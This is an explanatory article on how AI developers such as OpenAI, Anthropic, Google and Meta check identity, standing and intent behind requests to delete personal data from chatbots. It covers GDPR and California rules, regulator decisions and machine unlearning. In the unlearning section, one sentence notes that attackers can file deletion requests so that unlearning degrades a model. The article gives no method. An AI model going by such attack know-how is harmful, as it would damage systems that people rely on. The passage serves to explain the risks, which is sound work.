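# Verifying standing and intent behind data deletion requests to AI developers

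## What a deletion request to an AI developer involves

A deletion request to an AI developer is a demand that the company remove personal data about someone from its records, its training material or its product's answers. Privacy laws in Europe, California and elsewhere require companies to grant many of these requests. Before granting one, a company has to determine, often from little more than a web form, who is asking, whether the data concerns that person and whether the law entitles them to its removal.

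Suppose a dentist in Lyon hears from a patient that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, describes her as suspended from practice. She was never suspended, and she can complain even though she has never had a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* directs her to an online Privacy Portal with an option called "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". She must provide the personal details that appear in the answers, links to the specific chats, a contact email, proof of identity such as a government ID, and detailed reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate.

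Without an account, she will probably have to get the chat link from the patient. OpenAI judges accuracy from what she sends, since it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so she needs something like a letter from the professional register to show that the suspension never happened. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse. If it agrees, the claim stops appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but web pages and search results don't change.

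### Where the data sits

What OpenAI can do for her depends on where the false claim comes from, and there are four candidates.

The simplest case is the company's own database of account details and stored conversations, where ordinary deletion is enough and users can mostly do it themselves. Anthropic removes a deleted conversation with its chatbot Claude from the user's history immediately and from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to its privacy policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* gives the same 30 days for ChatGPT. Some data is kept longer. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, Anthropic kept safety-flagged content for up to seven years and feedback for ten, even after users deleted their data. Google keeps human-reviewed chats with its chatbot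 Gemini for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some participants mistakenly assumed that typing a prompt like "Delete" would remove their data. Account deletion does not help the dentist, because she has no chats to delete and cannot use her patients' accounts to remove anything they may have typed about her.

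A deletion request can also concern the training corpus, the text from which a developer builds its models. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists material from the public web, third-party datasets, data the company generates itself and some users' conversations. The remedy here is to leave the data out of future training. Users can control this with a setting, called "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT and "Keep activity" in Gemini. A person whose name came from a crawled web page has no such setting, and the developer has to find her data in the corpus before it can exclude it. Anthropic says it does not link incidental personal data to specific individuals, which limits what it can identify when someone makes a request.

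Meta, the owner of Facebook, no longer takes requests to delete personal information that came from outside its own services and was used to develop its AI. Saltman's *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, a guide from a company that sells deletion software, quotes Meta's statement that it provides no ability to access, download, correct or delete this third-party information. An earlier version of Meta's request form, described in Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*, had an option to request its deletion.

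Training also leaves traces in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An engineer can't look up the dentist's data in the weights and erase it. Retraining the model without her data would remove the traces, but *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the energy alone for a training run can cost several million dollars. Machine unlearning, which is meant to be cheaper, changes a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it.

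Unlearning is not yet reliable enough to meet a legal duty to delete data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the methods, describes a field still in its early stages. Researchers test unlearning by probing a model and measuring how its behaviour changes, but a model can pass these tests while the data remains recoverable. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one example can affect a model, does offer guarantees, but they weaken in large language models. An attacker can also submit deletion requests so that the unlearning process damages the model.

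Finally, the claim may come from outside the model. ChatGPT sometimes searches the web while it composes an answer, and it may have found the suspension on a page that OpenAI does not control. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a commentary on guidance from the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, explains that the request then has to go to whoever supplies that component of the system, who may not be the model's developer. If the source is a live web page, the dentist will also want its publisher to correct it, since other chatbots can read the same page.

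To keep information from retrieved pages out of a model's answers, the developer uses an output filter, a rule outside the model that blocks certain names or facts. Much of the filter's appeal is that it also blocks claims that come from the model's weights, so the developer doesn't need to work out whether a claim came from the weights or a retrieved page.

Filtering is imprecise, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* recounts a complaint by noyb, an Austrian privacy nonprofit, on behalf of a public figure about whom ChatGPT gave false information. OpenAI could block prompts containing the person's name but said it could not correct the one wrong fact. The CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, but according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, it prefers general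 rules against generating personal data to blacklists of names. Where retraining is feasible, the CNIL lets developers do it periodically and handle many requests at once.

In 2026, developers delete account data, give users a setting that controls training on their data, and handle requests from non-users by addressing the model's outputs. OpenAI promises to keep information out of ChatGPT's responses. Its help page does not explain how, but a filter seems most likely. Anthropic invites people to report a response that contains their data, and Google puts a "Report legal issue" option beneath each Gemini response. The one box on Meta's form is for a concern about a response, and none of the four companies offers unlearning to non-users.

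### What the law gives the requester

The main law she can rely on is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy statute. Under the GDPR, she is the data subject, the living person the data is about. OpenAI is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and must respond to her.

Article 12 of the GDPR sets out how a controller must handle requests. The controller has one month to respond, with two more for complex cases, and normally may not charge a fee. If it refuses a request, it must explain why and tell the requester that they can complain to a supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the law. It may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. It may refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", if it can prove that the description applies.

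Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds. The dentist can demand erasure if the controller no longer needs the data, if she withdraws the consent on which the controller relied, if she objects successfully, or if the processing is unlawful. The right also covers data that the controller has a legal duty to erase and data that an online service collected from a child. Falsity is not a listed ground, so she would have to object or argue that processing false data about her is unlawful because the GDPR requires accuracy. Even with a valid ground, her request can fail because Article 17 makes exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

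An objection under Article 21 is a demand that the controller stop using the data, for reasons arising from her own situation. She can object when the controller relies on "legitimate interests", meaning that it claims a justified need for the data and has not asked for consent. AI developers commonly rely on this basis. Google, for example, cites it for using publicly accessible information to develop its machine-learning technologies. After she objects, the controller must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

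*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) firmly maintains that the practical difficulty of removing one person from a trained model is not a compelling ground in law for rejecting an objection. The CNIL is less strict. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* says people can exercise their rights over training datasets and over any model that does not count as anonymous, but its *AI and GDPR* allows that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify a refusal. One way to reconcile these positions is to say that difficulty shouldn't affect whether a person's objection succeeds, but might affect what the developer must then do about it. A filter would be the obvious compromise. The CNIL's wording is still more useful to a developer that wants to refuse than to the person requesting deletion.

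The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, chose the right to erasure for its 2025 enforcement review because it is one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights and a frequent subject of complaints (EDPB, 2026).

The dentist would have had a much narrower right to deletion if she had lived in Sacramento. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets a consumer ask a business to delete personal information that the business has collected *from* her. That includes chats and account details, but not a news article that a crawler copied from someone else's website, even if every line is about her. It is less clear whether it includes a post she wrote on her own website that a crawler then copied. Anthropic's policy has similar wording. In the passage that ConductAtlas quotes, the deletion right covers data "collected from you when you use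 our Services", so someone who has never used the service has no such data to delete. The law varies across other American states, and by Saltman's count roughly half have no comprehensive privacy law.

### What the developers ask for

The table covers requests like the dentist's, about what a chatbot says about a person. Account holders who want to get a copy of their own chats or delete them face a different, easier check. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* tells users who want a copy of their data to make sure they can access the email inbox or phone number on the account, because they may need to verify that they own it.

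| Developer | Proof of identity | Evidence of the output | Reasons | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government ID or alternative proof | Links to the chats | Detailed reasons | May ask for documents |
| Anthropic | Name and email; no document listed | Screenshots or details of the response, the prompt, or URLs | Not listed, beyond "relevant detail" | Not mentioned |
| Google | None listed in the reporting steps | The report starts from the response itself | A reason selected on the form | Not mentioned |
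| Meta, as described by Saltman | "Your details"; no document mentioned | A ticked box stating a concern about a response | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI asks for the most, at least up front. Its terms for US residents, which appear under the title *Korea privacy policy*, also say that it may ask people without accounts for extra personal data and will not honour a request if it cannot verify the requester. An authorised agent, who makes requests for another person, must present signed written permission. So the dentist, who has never dealt with OpenAI, may have to send it a passport scan to get one sentence removed.

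The table entries that list few requirements may be incomplete. Anthropic's instructions on training data don't list an identity document, but according to ConductAtlas's summary of its privacy policy, the company promises to verify identity before it processes a deletion request. The steps for a legal report in Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* end with an instruction to follow the on-screen prompts, which may include further questions. Meta has a separate objection form for people with accounts. According to Comparitech, the form requires the account's email address, but giving a reason is optional. Meta restricts objections to cases where it relies on legitimate interests or the public interest, or uses the data for direct marketing.

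Google runs a strict identity check elsewhere, in its procedure for complaints about likeness. To report that someone used Gemini to fake their picture, a person must sign in to a personal account, give their full legal name and pass a selfie check that confirms a live face. Google may then act against the user who made the image, but it does not accept content removal requests through this process. A selfie makes sense for these complaints because Google can compare it with the face in the image, but it would not show whether a dentist's licence was ever suspended.

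### Standing, intent and the two errors

These forms raise two separate questions about the requester. *Standing* is the right to make a request about particular data, either as the data subject or as someone authorized to act for them. *Intent* is the requester's purpose, as distinct from the ground they cite.

Proof of identity alone may not establish a requester's standing or intent. Suppose ChatGPT says that a dentist was suspended, and a dentist with that name requests deletion. Her passport can confirm who she is, but not whether the answer is about her or a colleague with the same name, so she could pass the identity check and still lack standing. This problem rarely arises with account data, because whoever controls the login is usually the person whose chats they are. Even when identity and standing are clear, intent may not be. If she really had been suspended and wanted the information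 removed before a patient's lawyer found it, her request form would look much the same as one submitted for another reason.

A company that screens deletion requests can wrongly grant a request or wrongly refuse one. A wrongful grant might let an ex-partner wipe someone's chat history, or let a suspended dentist keep a chatbot from mentioning the suspension. A wrongful refusal leaves an honest person with a damaging claim that a chatbot will keep repeating to strangers. Most checks that reduce one error increase the other, and when fraud is rare, even an accurate check can turn away more honest people than impostors. For example, if a company received 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its check caught 90 percent of the frauds but wrongly failed 2 percent of honest requesters, it would stop 900 frauds and refuse 1,980 honest people. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on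 how much harm each fraud would have done and how easily the people wrongly refused can try again.

Real figures of this kind are scarce. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers users worldwide despite its name, lists 751,976 deletion requests in 2024, of which the company denied 12,728, or 1.7 percent. OpenAI responded in under 72 hours on average, so software probably handled most of the requests. It attributes denials to "factors such as the inability to verify the account". A requester who could not be verified could be an impostor or an honest user who had lost access to an old email address, and OpenAI does not publish how many there were of each. It also does not report requests like the dentist's separately from routine account deletions, which would far outnumber them.

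The counts also leave out people who never submit a request. *Privy* (2026), which presents a browser tool that guides people through privacy requests, reports that the vast majority of people have never exercised a data right, and that without help many give up before they start. If the dentist gives up at the line about chat links, OpenAI's figures will not include her.

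## Who is entitled to make a request

Most people who ask for deletion want their own data deleted. The Lyon dentist has standing because she is alive and ChatGPT's answer is about her. She doesn't have to cite an article of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) tell controllers not to reject requests that omit the legal basis. The guidelines concern access requests, in which people ask for a copy of their data, but much of the advice also applies to erasure because Article 12 governs both, as the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) indicates.

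Being harmed by an answer does not give someone standing to request deletion. The guidelines give the example of a manager who keeps finding another car in his reserved parking space and asks the operator of the security cameras for data about the driver. He has a real grievance, but the data is about someone else, so the GDPR gives him no right to it. Similarly, the dentist's business partner may lose patients because of what ChatGPT says about the dentist, but he can't demand its removal unless she authorises him.

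### The dead, companies and officials

The GDPR protects natural persons, meaning human beings rather than organisations, and recital 27 excludes the dead. According to the EDPB, the practical aim of the right of access is to give people control over their own data. A dead person can't exercise that control, and the heirs may not want what the deceased would have wanted. The GDPR leaves the handling of dead people's data to national law, which varies a good deal.

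France's Data Protection Act lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after death. Without instructions, the heirs can close the dead person's accounts and object to further processing. Italy's Privacy Code goes further, extending the GDPR's rights to anyone with an interest of their own, an agent of the deceased, or a relative with family reasons that deserve protection. Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after death. An heir therefore has to prove the death and the relationship, and identify a national rule that gives heirs the right to make the request.

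Sometimes a relative doesn't need such a rule. If a chatbot says that a dead man passed a hereditary disease to his daughter, the claim is also about her, so she can make a request in her own name.

A company has no standing to request erasure under the GDPR. If ChatGPT falsely says that a chain of dental clinics defrauded insurers, the chain has to turn to defamation or unfair-competition law. The GDPR's free procedure, with its short deadline, makes sense for an individual who knows much less than the organisation holding the data. If companies could use it to protect their reputations, they could remove criticism cheaply without going to court.

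The distinction between people and companies is less clear when a business carries its owner's name. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that a legal person can claim data protection under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights only where its official title identifies a natural person. A director can also make a request about a sentence that identifies her. She would have standing over "Dr Martin falsified the invoices", but over "the clinic falsified the invoices" only if readers could tell that it referred to her.

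Public officials keep their rights as individuals, including over information about their work. A mayor can ask OpenAI to remove a false claim about a bribe, though OpenAI will consider the mayor's public role when deciding whether to grant the request. A ministry that wants a chatbot to stop criticising its policy is not a data subject, even if a senior official signs the request. Some public bodies have separate powers to compel deletion. For example, a supervisory authority can order erasure under Article 58 of the GDPR. A developer that receives such a demand should ask for the order and its legal basis, because an official letterhead isn't proof of either.

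### Acting for someone else

A representative's standing comes from the person they represent, so a developer has to check that the representative has authority to act for that person. The GDPR has no rules on how to prove this authority. The EDPB refers controllers to national law on matters such as powers of attorney, and expects controllers to be able to show that the authority existed.

When a parent asks a developer to remove information about a ten-year-old, the child is still the data subject. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Can anyone else make an access request on my behalf?* allows guardians to exercise a child's rights when this serves the child's best interests, but gives them no automatic claim to the data. An older child may be mature enough to make the request alone.

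California requires businesses to have a reasonable way of checking that someone who asks to delete the data of a child under 13 is the child's parent or guardian. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2026) lists methods including a form signed under penalty of perjury, a card payment, a video call with trained staff, and an identity document checked against a database. Most of these are better at showing that the requester is an adult than that the adult is this child's parent. A birth certificate would name both parent and child, but it wouldn't show whether a court had since taken away the parent's custody.

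Lawyers usually face fewer checks than other representatives. The Irish regulator considers it reasonable to comply with an access request from a person's own solicitor. Under some national laws, the controller only has to check who the lawyer is, for instance by looking them up in the bar's register. Elsewhere, a lawyer needs a document from the client like anyone else.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person mandate a qualifying non-profit to complain to a supervisory authority or go to court for them. Noyb, the Austrian group that complained about ChatGPT's false answers, represents people in this way. Member states may also let such groups complain without a mandate. The article does not cover the original erasure request, so a non-profit that writes to OpenAI for the dentist needs her authorization, just as a commercial service would.

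Commercial deletion services cause the most difficulty because they file for many people at once, often through software. California has the more detailed rules. According to the CPPA, a business may ask an authorised agent for proof that the consumer signed a permission. It may also require the consumer either to verify their own identity or to confirm directly that they authorised the agent. It can't make the consumer resubmit the request. These extra checks don't apply if the agent holds a power of attorney under the state's probate code, but a business can't require the agent to have one.

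A signed permission is weak evidence because the developer rarely has another signature to compare it with. Direct confirmation works better for account holders, because the developer can write to the email address it has on file. For someone like the dentist, the only address may be one the agent supplied, and a dishonest agent could supply an address it controls. The developer would have to find her independently, perhaps through her practice's phone number.

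In Europe, the EDPB tells controllers to make sure that an online portal submitting requests for someone is acting legitimately, and to handle those requests on time. A controller that doubts the portal's security can send a copy of the data to the person by another route. This does little for deletion requests, where the danger is that the company destroys data it should have kept. The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes unlawful destruction, so a developer that deletes an account for an unauthorised agent may have to report a breach.

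### California's deletion platform

California deals with residence, and part of the authority problem, before any company sees the request. Its Delete Act covers data brokers, which gather and sell information about people who didn't give it to them directly. Brokers must collect deletion requests from a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026.

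Brokers had to start processing the requests on August 1. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from CalPrivacy (the CPPA's current name), reported that 325,000 Californians had signed up as of July. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) put the number at more than 550,000 by the beginning of October. Each request goes to more than 650 brokers. For 99 percent of the people who signed up, at least one broker had deleted data, and for 70 percent, a hundred or more had. CalPrivacy did not say how many people failed the residency check, so the burden on honest requesters is unknown.

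A person must first prove residence through the California Identity Gateway, which also verifies identities for other public services, including transit (California Department of Technology, *California gives residents new control over who profits from their personal data*, 2026). DROP stores only the result of this check. Anyone who fails can't submit a request, but has ten calendar days to ask for a review and explain why they count as a resident (CPPA, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*). An earlier draft of these rules said only that the agency might require verification, but the CPPA (2025) made it compulsory.

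An agent can help only after the client has passed the check, and the client or agent must disclose the agent's name and email address. A deletion service therefore can't sign up people who have never heard of it. Optery, one such service, offers help with DROP on these terms and also files requests directly with brokers, including some not registered in California.

To find the right records, DROP turns each email address, phone number or other identifier into a scrambled code. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches. They are not allowed to contact the person to verify the request, so they can't obstruct it with follow-up questions, but they also can't ask whether an agent entered the right details. If one identifier matches several people, as a shared phone number might, the broker stops selling data about all of them but deletes none of it.

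This is a sensible compromise for brokers, since few people would miss a marketing profile deleted by mistake, but it would be reckless for chat histories. DROP applies to an AI developer only if the developer is a data broker, but any developer could copy its practice of having someone else check residence and report only a yes or no.

### Where the requester lives

The GDPR applies regardless of a person's citizenship. Under Article 3, it applies when a company processes data in the context of an establishment in the EU, wherever the person lives. It also applies when a company outside the EU offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A Moroccan student in Lyon has the same rights as a French dentist there. If the dentist moved to Sacramento, her French citizenship alone would not give her GDPR rights, although she might still have them if her data were processed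 in the context of an EU office's activities.

California's privacy law protects residents of the state. Its definition of a resident comes from tax rules and covers people who are in California for more than a temporary purpose and people who have their permanent home there but are temporarily away. This excludes a tourist in Los Angeles but probably includes a Californian who spends a year studying in Lyon, who can also invoke the GDPR.

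California residents will gain a broader deletion right on January 1, 2027. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) announced the law, signed on September 27, which extends the right beyond data collected from the consumer to data obtained from third parties. Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already have this broader right. The change may be of limited help to people named on crawled web pages, because California's definition of personal information excludes much of what is lawfully public. A suspension that ChatGPT invented would be harder to describe as public information, but it is unclear whether the company would be considered to have "obtained" it.

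AI developers seem to pay little attention to where requesters live. OpenAI's instructions do not list proof of address, but Kanary's *How to Remove Yourself from OpenAI and Other AI Companies* (2023), a blog post from a deletion service, told readers to expect to be asked for proof of address, residency or citizenship. OpenAI may have dropped the requirement, or Kanary may have guessed wrong. The identity document that OpenAI asks for may still reveal a country, although a passport shows nationality and usually no address.

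Leaving out a proof-of-residence check is probably the right choice. An abusive ex-partner often lives in the same country as the victim and would pass, while an honest person who has just moved, or whose name isn't on the household bills, could fail.

### Two hundred identical letters

Suppose a reputation firm sends OpenAI 200 letters on behalf of clients in France. The letters are identical except for the names, and each asks OpenAI to remove "outdated and irrelevant" information.

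| Clients | What the firm encloses | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 170 living people | A signed permission for each, covering deletion requests to OpenAI | Yes, if the permissions are genuine and the answers are about them |
| 14 living people | Only their names on a client list | The clients may have standing, but the firm has not shown authority |
| 9 companies | A contract signed by a director | None under the GDPR |
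| 7 dead people | A contract signed by a relative | Depends on heirship and on any instructions the person left |

The identical wording of the requests does not show whether the clients are entitled to make them. The EDPB has suggested that regulators publish a template for erasure requests, which would produce many identical letters. Standing also does not depend on whether the clients are paying or how many of them there are, even if there are 200. But if forty permissions are signed in the same handwriting, OpenAI has good reason to doubt them.

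The requests could still fail on their merits because of their wording, since a sentence that fits 200 people is unlikely to explain what is wrong with an answer about any one of them. The developer would then have grounds to ask for more detail or to refuse a particular request, but the wording wouldn't show that the firm lacked authority.

Now suppose OpenAI contacts the 170 clients who apparently signed, using addresses it found independently. Of these, 160 confirm, three say they have never heard of the firm, and seven don't reply. Some reputation firms do deceive, so the three denials justify checking everything else this firm sends. The seven who didn't reply may have taken an unexpected email about personal data for phishing, so OpenAI should try to reach them another way before refusing their requests. Rejecting the whole batch would stop three unauthorised requests, but it would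 also turn away 160 people who confirmed that they wanted the firm to act for them.

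## When a developer may demand proof of identity

Under the GDPR, a company may ask someone to prove their identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who they are. European regulators have repeatedly ruled against companies that demanded an identity document from everyone who wanted their data erased. Most of those companies were dealing with account holders, though, and could have asked them to log in. The dentist in Lyon has no ChatGPT account, so OpenAI has a stronger reason to ask for her passport, but that reason may still not be good enough.

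### What the GDPR allows

Article 12(2) requires a controller to help people exercise their rights. An identity check makes a request harder, so the controller has to justify the check.

The usual justification for demanding proof of identity is reasonable doubt, under Article 12(6). The doubt has to be about who the person is, not whether the dentist was really suspended. The developer may ask only for information it needs to confirm her identity, so it can break the rule by asking for too much even when it has good grounds for doubt.

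The data minimisation principle in Article 5 also applies to identity checks. A controller should collect no more personal data than it needs. A passport scan contains a photograph, a date of birth and a document number, which is a lot to give a company when the requester wants it to hold less data.

Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to know who its data is about doesn't have to collect more information just to answer requests. If it can show that it can't identify someone, it must tell them so where possible, and their rights of access and erasure don't apply unless they supply information that lets it identify them. Article 11 doesn't suspend the right to object, but Article 12(2) lets a controller refuse an objection if it can show that it can't identify the person.

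An AI developer could rely on Article 11 to refuse requests about crawled text, because it may hold thousands of pages that mention a Dr Martin without knowing which Dr Martin is asking. If she sends the URL of a page about her, the developer may be able to find that page in its corpus. If it does, it can no longer refuse her request on this ground.

The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a summary of Guidelines 01/2022, distinguishes "identification", which means finding the data that refers to a requester, from "authentication", which means confirming the requester's identity. The dentist's chat link helps OpenAI with identification, and her passport is for authentication.

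A woman asked Klarna, a Swedish bank that handles payments for online shops, for a copy of her data in 2018 and again in 2020. Klarna could not find the email addresses she gave. In its *Final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2025), the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection accepted that Klarna had been unable to identify her data and could rely on Article 11, but reprimanded the bank for asking for more information than it needed to confirm who she was.

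In another case before the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2025), Klarna had told a customer that Article 11(2) obliged it to identify customers before complying with their requests. Klarna misread the provision, which excuses a company that can't identify someone but doesn't require a company to demand more information from people it could already identify.

Guidelines 01/2022 add a proportionality test. Before choosing a check, a company should consider how sensitive the data is, what the person is asking for, the context of the request and the damage improper disclosure could cause. For an online account, the user's normal login should be enough. *EDPB updated guidelines on right of access to personal data* (2023), a blog post on the final version, quotes the board's view that a copy of an identity card "should generally not be considered an appropriate way of authentication".

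### How regulators have applied it

The EDPB's *Summary Final Decision Art 60* describes a French case decided in January 2019. A customer asked a company to erase their data, and the company asked for a scan of an identity document and a sample signature, neither of which it had required when the customer opened the account. It routinely asked requesters for identity documents, whatever country they lived in. The French regulator found no basis for reasonable doubt about the customer's identity and reprimanded the company. The regulator considered it disproportionate to demand an identity document from someone who makes a request while logged in, but would allow this if the company suspected identity theft or a hijacked account.

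*One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest* (Mantelero, 2026), written for the EDPB, covers 551 decisions on erasure that European regulators reached under their procedure for cross-border cases. In one case it describes, a company's customers dealt with it online. Mantelero points out that this was not in itself a reason to doubt who they were.

The digest also covers an Irish decision of December 2020 against Groupon, which sells discount vouchers. Groupon's policy had been to require a copy of a national identity card with every erasure request. The Data Protection Commission found that Groupon had asked for the card because of this policy and had no specific doubt about the complainant. Groupon could have deleted the data when the complainant first asked, so it also broke the law by continuing to process the data while waiting for the card. The regulator issued a reprimand. The finding on delay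 matters for people who give up when asked for a document, because it means a company can't use an unjustified demand as a reason to keep their data.

A company has a stronger case for demanding ID when an account is suspended, since the user may not be able to log in, but a regulator may still reject the demand. The EDPB's *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2022) concerns a social media platform that asked a man with a suspended account for photographic ID. The platform said it needed to prevent fraudulent requests. The Irish regulator ruled against it in April 2022. The man could have opened his account with only an email address and a phone number, and the platform could have used either to verify him. The regulator reprimanded the platform and gave it three months to change its procedures, but did not fine it, partly because the platform did not generally ask for ID.

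Airbnb explained the danger in more detail. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Access Request Complaints*, it argued that someone who fraudulently deleted a host's account could cause cancelled bookings and destroy the host's goodwill. A guest might lose their accommodation while travelling abroad. These are real harms, but Airbnb had a less intrusive way to verify the complainant, since it eventually did so by letting them log in. In September 2022, the regulator found that the demand for photographic ID broke the rule on data minimisation and had no valid legal basis. It reprimanded Airbnb and ordered it to stop requiring photographic ID for erasure unless it could show a legal basis.

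A login doesn't protect against an impostor who has the password. The French regulator's exception for hijacked accounts covers this case, but only if the company has some sign that the account has been hijacked.

In 2022, the Dutch regulator announced a much heavier penalty, a fine of €525,000 against DPG Media. The publisher had required a copy of an identity document from people who asked to see or erase their data without logging in to an online account. DPG contested the fine. Of these cases, this one is closest to the dentist's, because the people making the requests were not logged in. However, a publisher can usually check a request against something it has on file about a subscriber, such as a delivery address.

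Regulators have sometimes agreed that a company had reason to doubt a requester's identity. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Decision pursuant to Article 60 under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) concerns a man who asked Klarna, a bank, to erase his data in August 2020. He gave his name, his email address and a shop where he had used Klarna. Klarna asked him for further details, including an invoice number and an invoice amount. The regulator accepted that a bank could reasonably doubt his identity based on the information he had given, and that the identification requirements should be relatively high because of the harm an impostor could do.

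Klarna lost because it had asked for more details than it needed. It said various combinations of them would have been enough and it had listed them all for the customer's convenience. The man had to search through old purchases for information the bank might not have needed. The regulator reprimanded Klarna. The bank began erasing his data in October 2022, more than two years after he asked.

The Austrian Data Protection Authority's *Final Decision*, from April 2025, rejected a complaint from a man who had emailed a large payment provider to request a copy of his data. The company couldn't match his email address to an account, so it asked him three times to verify his request, which he could have done just by logging in. He never replied. The decision also said that companies have no general obligation to identify requesters and must assess doubts case by case.

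For most companies, the financial risk of asking for too much proof of identity is small. Fines for violating people's rights can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Mantelero found that most erasure cases ended in a settlement or a reprimand. The seven recurring problems that the EDPB identified in its survey of 764 controllers don't include excessive identity checks. Companies may have learned from the earlier decisions, or the survey may have missed the problem because it questioned the companies and not the people who had abandoned their requests.

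### Is a false erasure less harmful than a false disclosure?

Mantelero describes a simpler approach that limits strong authentication to access requests, where a mistake could disclose someone's data to a stranger. Objections don't carry that risk. He cites a 2025 decision in which the Swedish regulator said that for objections to certain kinds of processing there is "normally no reason to authenticate, and sometimes even to identify" the person. He suggests in parentheses that the same exclusion could extend to erasure requests.

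A company has good reason to treat access requests differently, because it can't undo a disclosure. If an abusive ex-partner obtains a copy of someone's conversations with Claude, the company can't take back what he has learned. But if he tricks the company into removing a sentence from its chatbot's answers, it can restore the sentence later.

But some erasures can't be undone either. A chat history might contain the only draft of a novel, or a record of threats that a woman was keeping for a court case. An ex-partner might want to destroy that record more than he wants to read it. Airbnb's examples also show that a false deletion can cost people money or leave them stranded, even if it discloses nothing.

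The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's decision on objections supports the first part of Mantelero's argument, but the regulator doesn't seem to share his view of erasure. In its decision on the man who wanted his data erased, it told companies to consider the harm of deleting the wrong person's data as well as the harm of disclosing it. Mantelero's suggestion is therefore only a proposal, and a developer that relied on it to delete accounts without any authentication would be taking a considerable risk.

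Accepting less proof of identity makes more sense for requests that don't involve deleting an account. Leaving a web page out of the next training run doesn't remove it from the web, and a developer can switch off an output filter. A person wrongly affected by either will usually lose much less than someone whose account is wrongly deleted.

A false removal can also hide facts from the public. This concern is serious, but an identity check is mostly the wrong response to it. If a dentist has been suspended, she has the strongest motive to hide it, and she can prove her identity with a genuine passport. To protect the public's access to the information, OpenAI has to examine whether the claim is true and whether people have a legitimate interest in it.

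An impostor could still do harm by asking a developer to block someone's name. A rival practice could pretend to be the dentist and ask OpenAI to stop mentioning her at all. If OpenAI agreed, ChatGPT would no longer recommend her to people looking for a dentist in Lyon, and she might not find out for months. Authentication would protect her from this. A request to block a name therefore deserves a stricter identity check than a request to remove one false claim, even if both come through the same form.

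### California's sliding scale

California's privacy regulations require a business to verify the identity of a consumer who requests deletion to either a "reasonable" or a "reasonably high" degree of certainty, depending on how sensitive the information is and how much harm an unauthorised deletion would cause. The regulations' examples are family photographs, which may require the higher degree, and browsing history, which may require only the lower one.

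If a requester has no account, a business can verify their identity to a reasonable degree of certainty by matching at least two pieces of information they provide with reliable information it already has. The higher degree of certainty may require at least three pieces and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. A business should generally avoid asking for new information if what it already holds is enough. It should also avoid collecting especially sensitive identifiers, such as driver's licence numbers, unless it needs them for verification.

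California doesn't allow businesses to require verification when a consumer opts out of having their data sold or shared for targeted advertising. A business can ask for the details it needs to find the person's records, and it can refuse a request if it has good, documented reasons to believe the request is fraudulent. The reasoning is similar to the Swedish regulator's on objections. Someone who falsely opts another person out of data sales gains almost nothing, and the victim loses little.

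The CPPA enforced this distinction twice in 2025. In March, it announced that the carmaker Honda would pay $632,500, partly because its form required people who wanted to opt out or limit the use of their sensitive data to give their name, full postal address, email address and phone number. Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its records.

The agency found that Honda made 119 consumers give too much information, denied the requests of 20 because it required verification, and made another 14 confirm directly that they had authorised an agent. These violations accounted for $382,500 of the penalty. The rest of the case concerned Honda's cookie controls and its contracts with advertising companies.

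In May, the CPPA fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178. The company had asked consumers for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document, and had required them to verify their identity even to opt out. Its opt-out tool had also not worked for 40 days. The company used an outside vendor's privacy software, but the agency did not accept this as an excuse.

Honda's figures provide a rare count of people subjected to an unjustified identity check. About one in eight of them had a request denied for lack of verification. The figures don't show how many impostors the check stopped, but an impostor can't have had much to gain. Neither case tested how much proof a business may require before it deletes something valuable.

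### An account holder and a stranger

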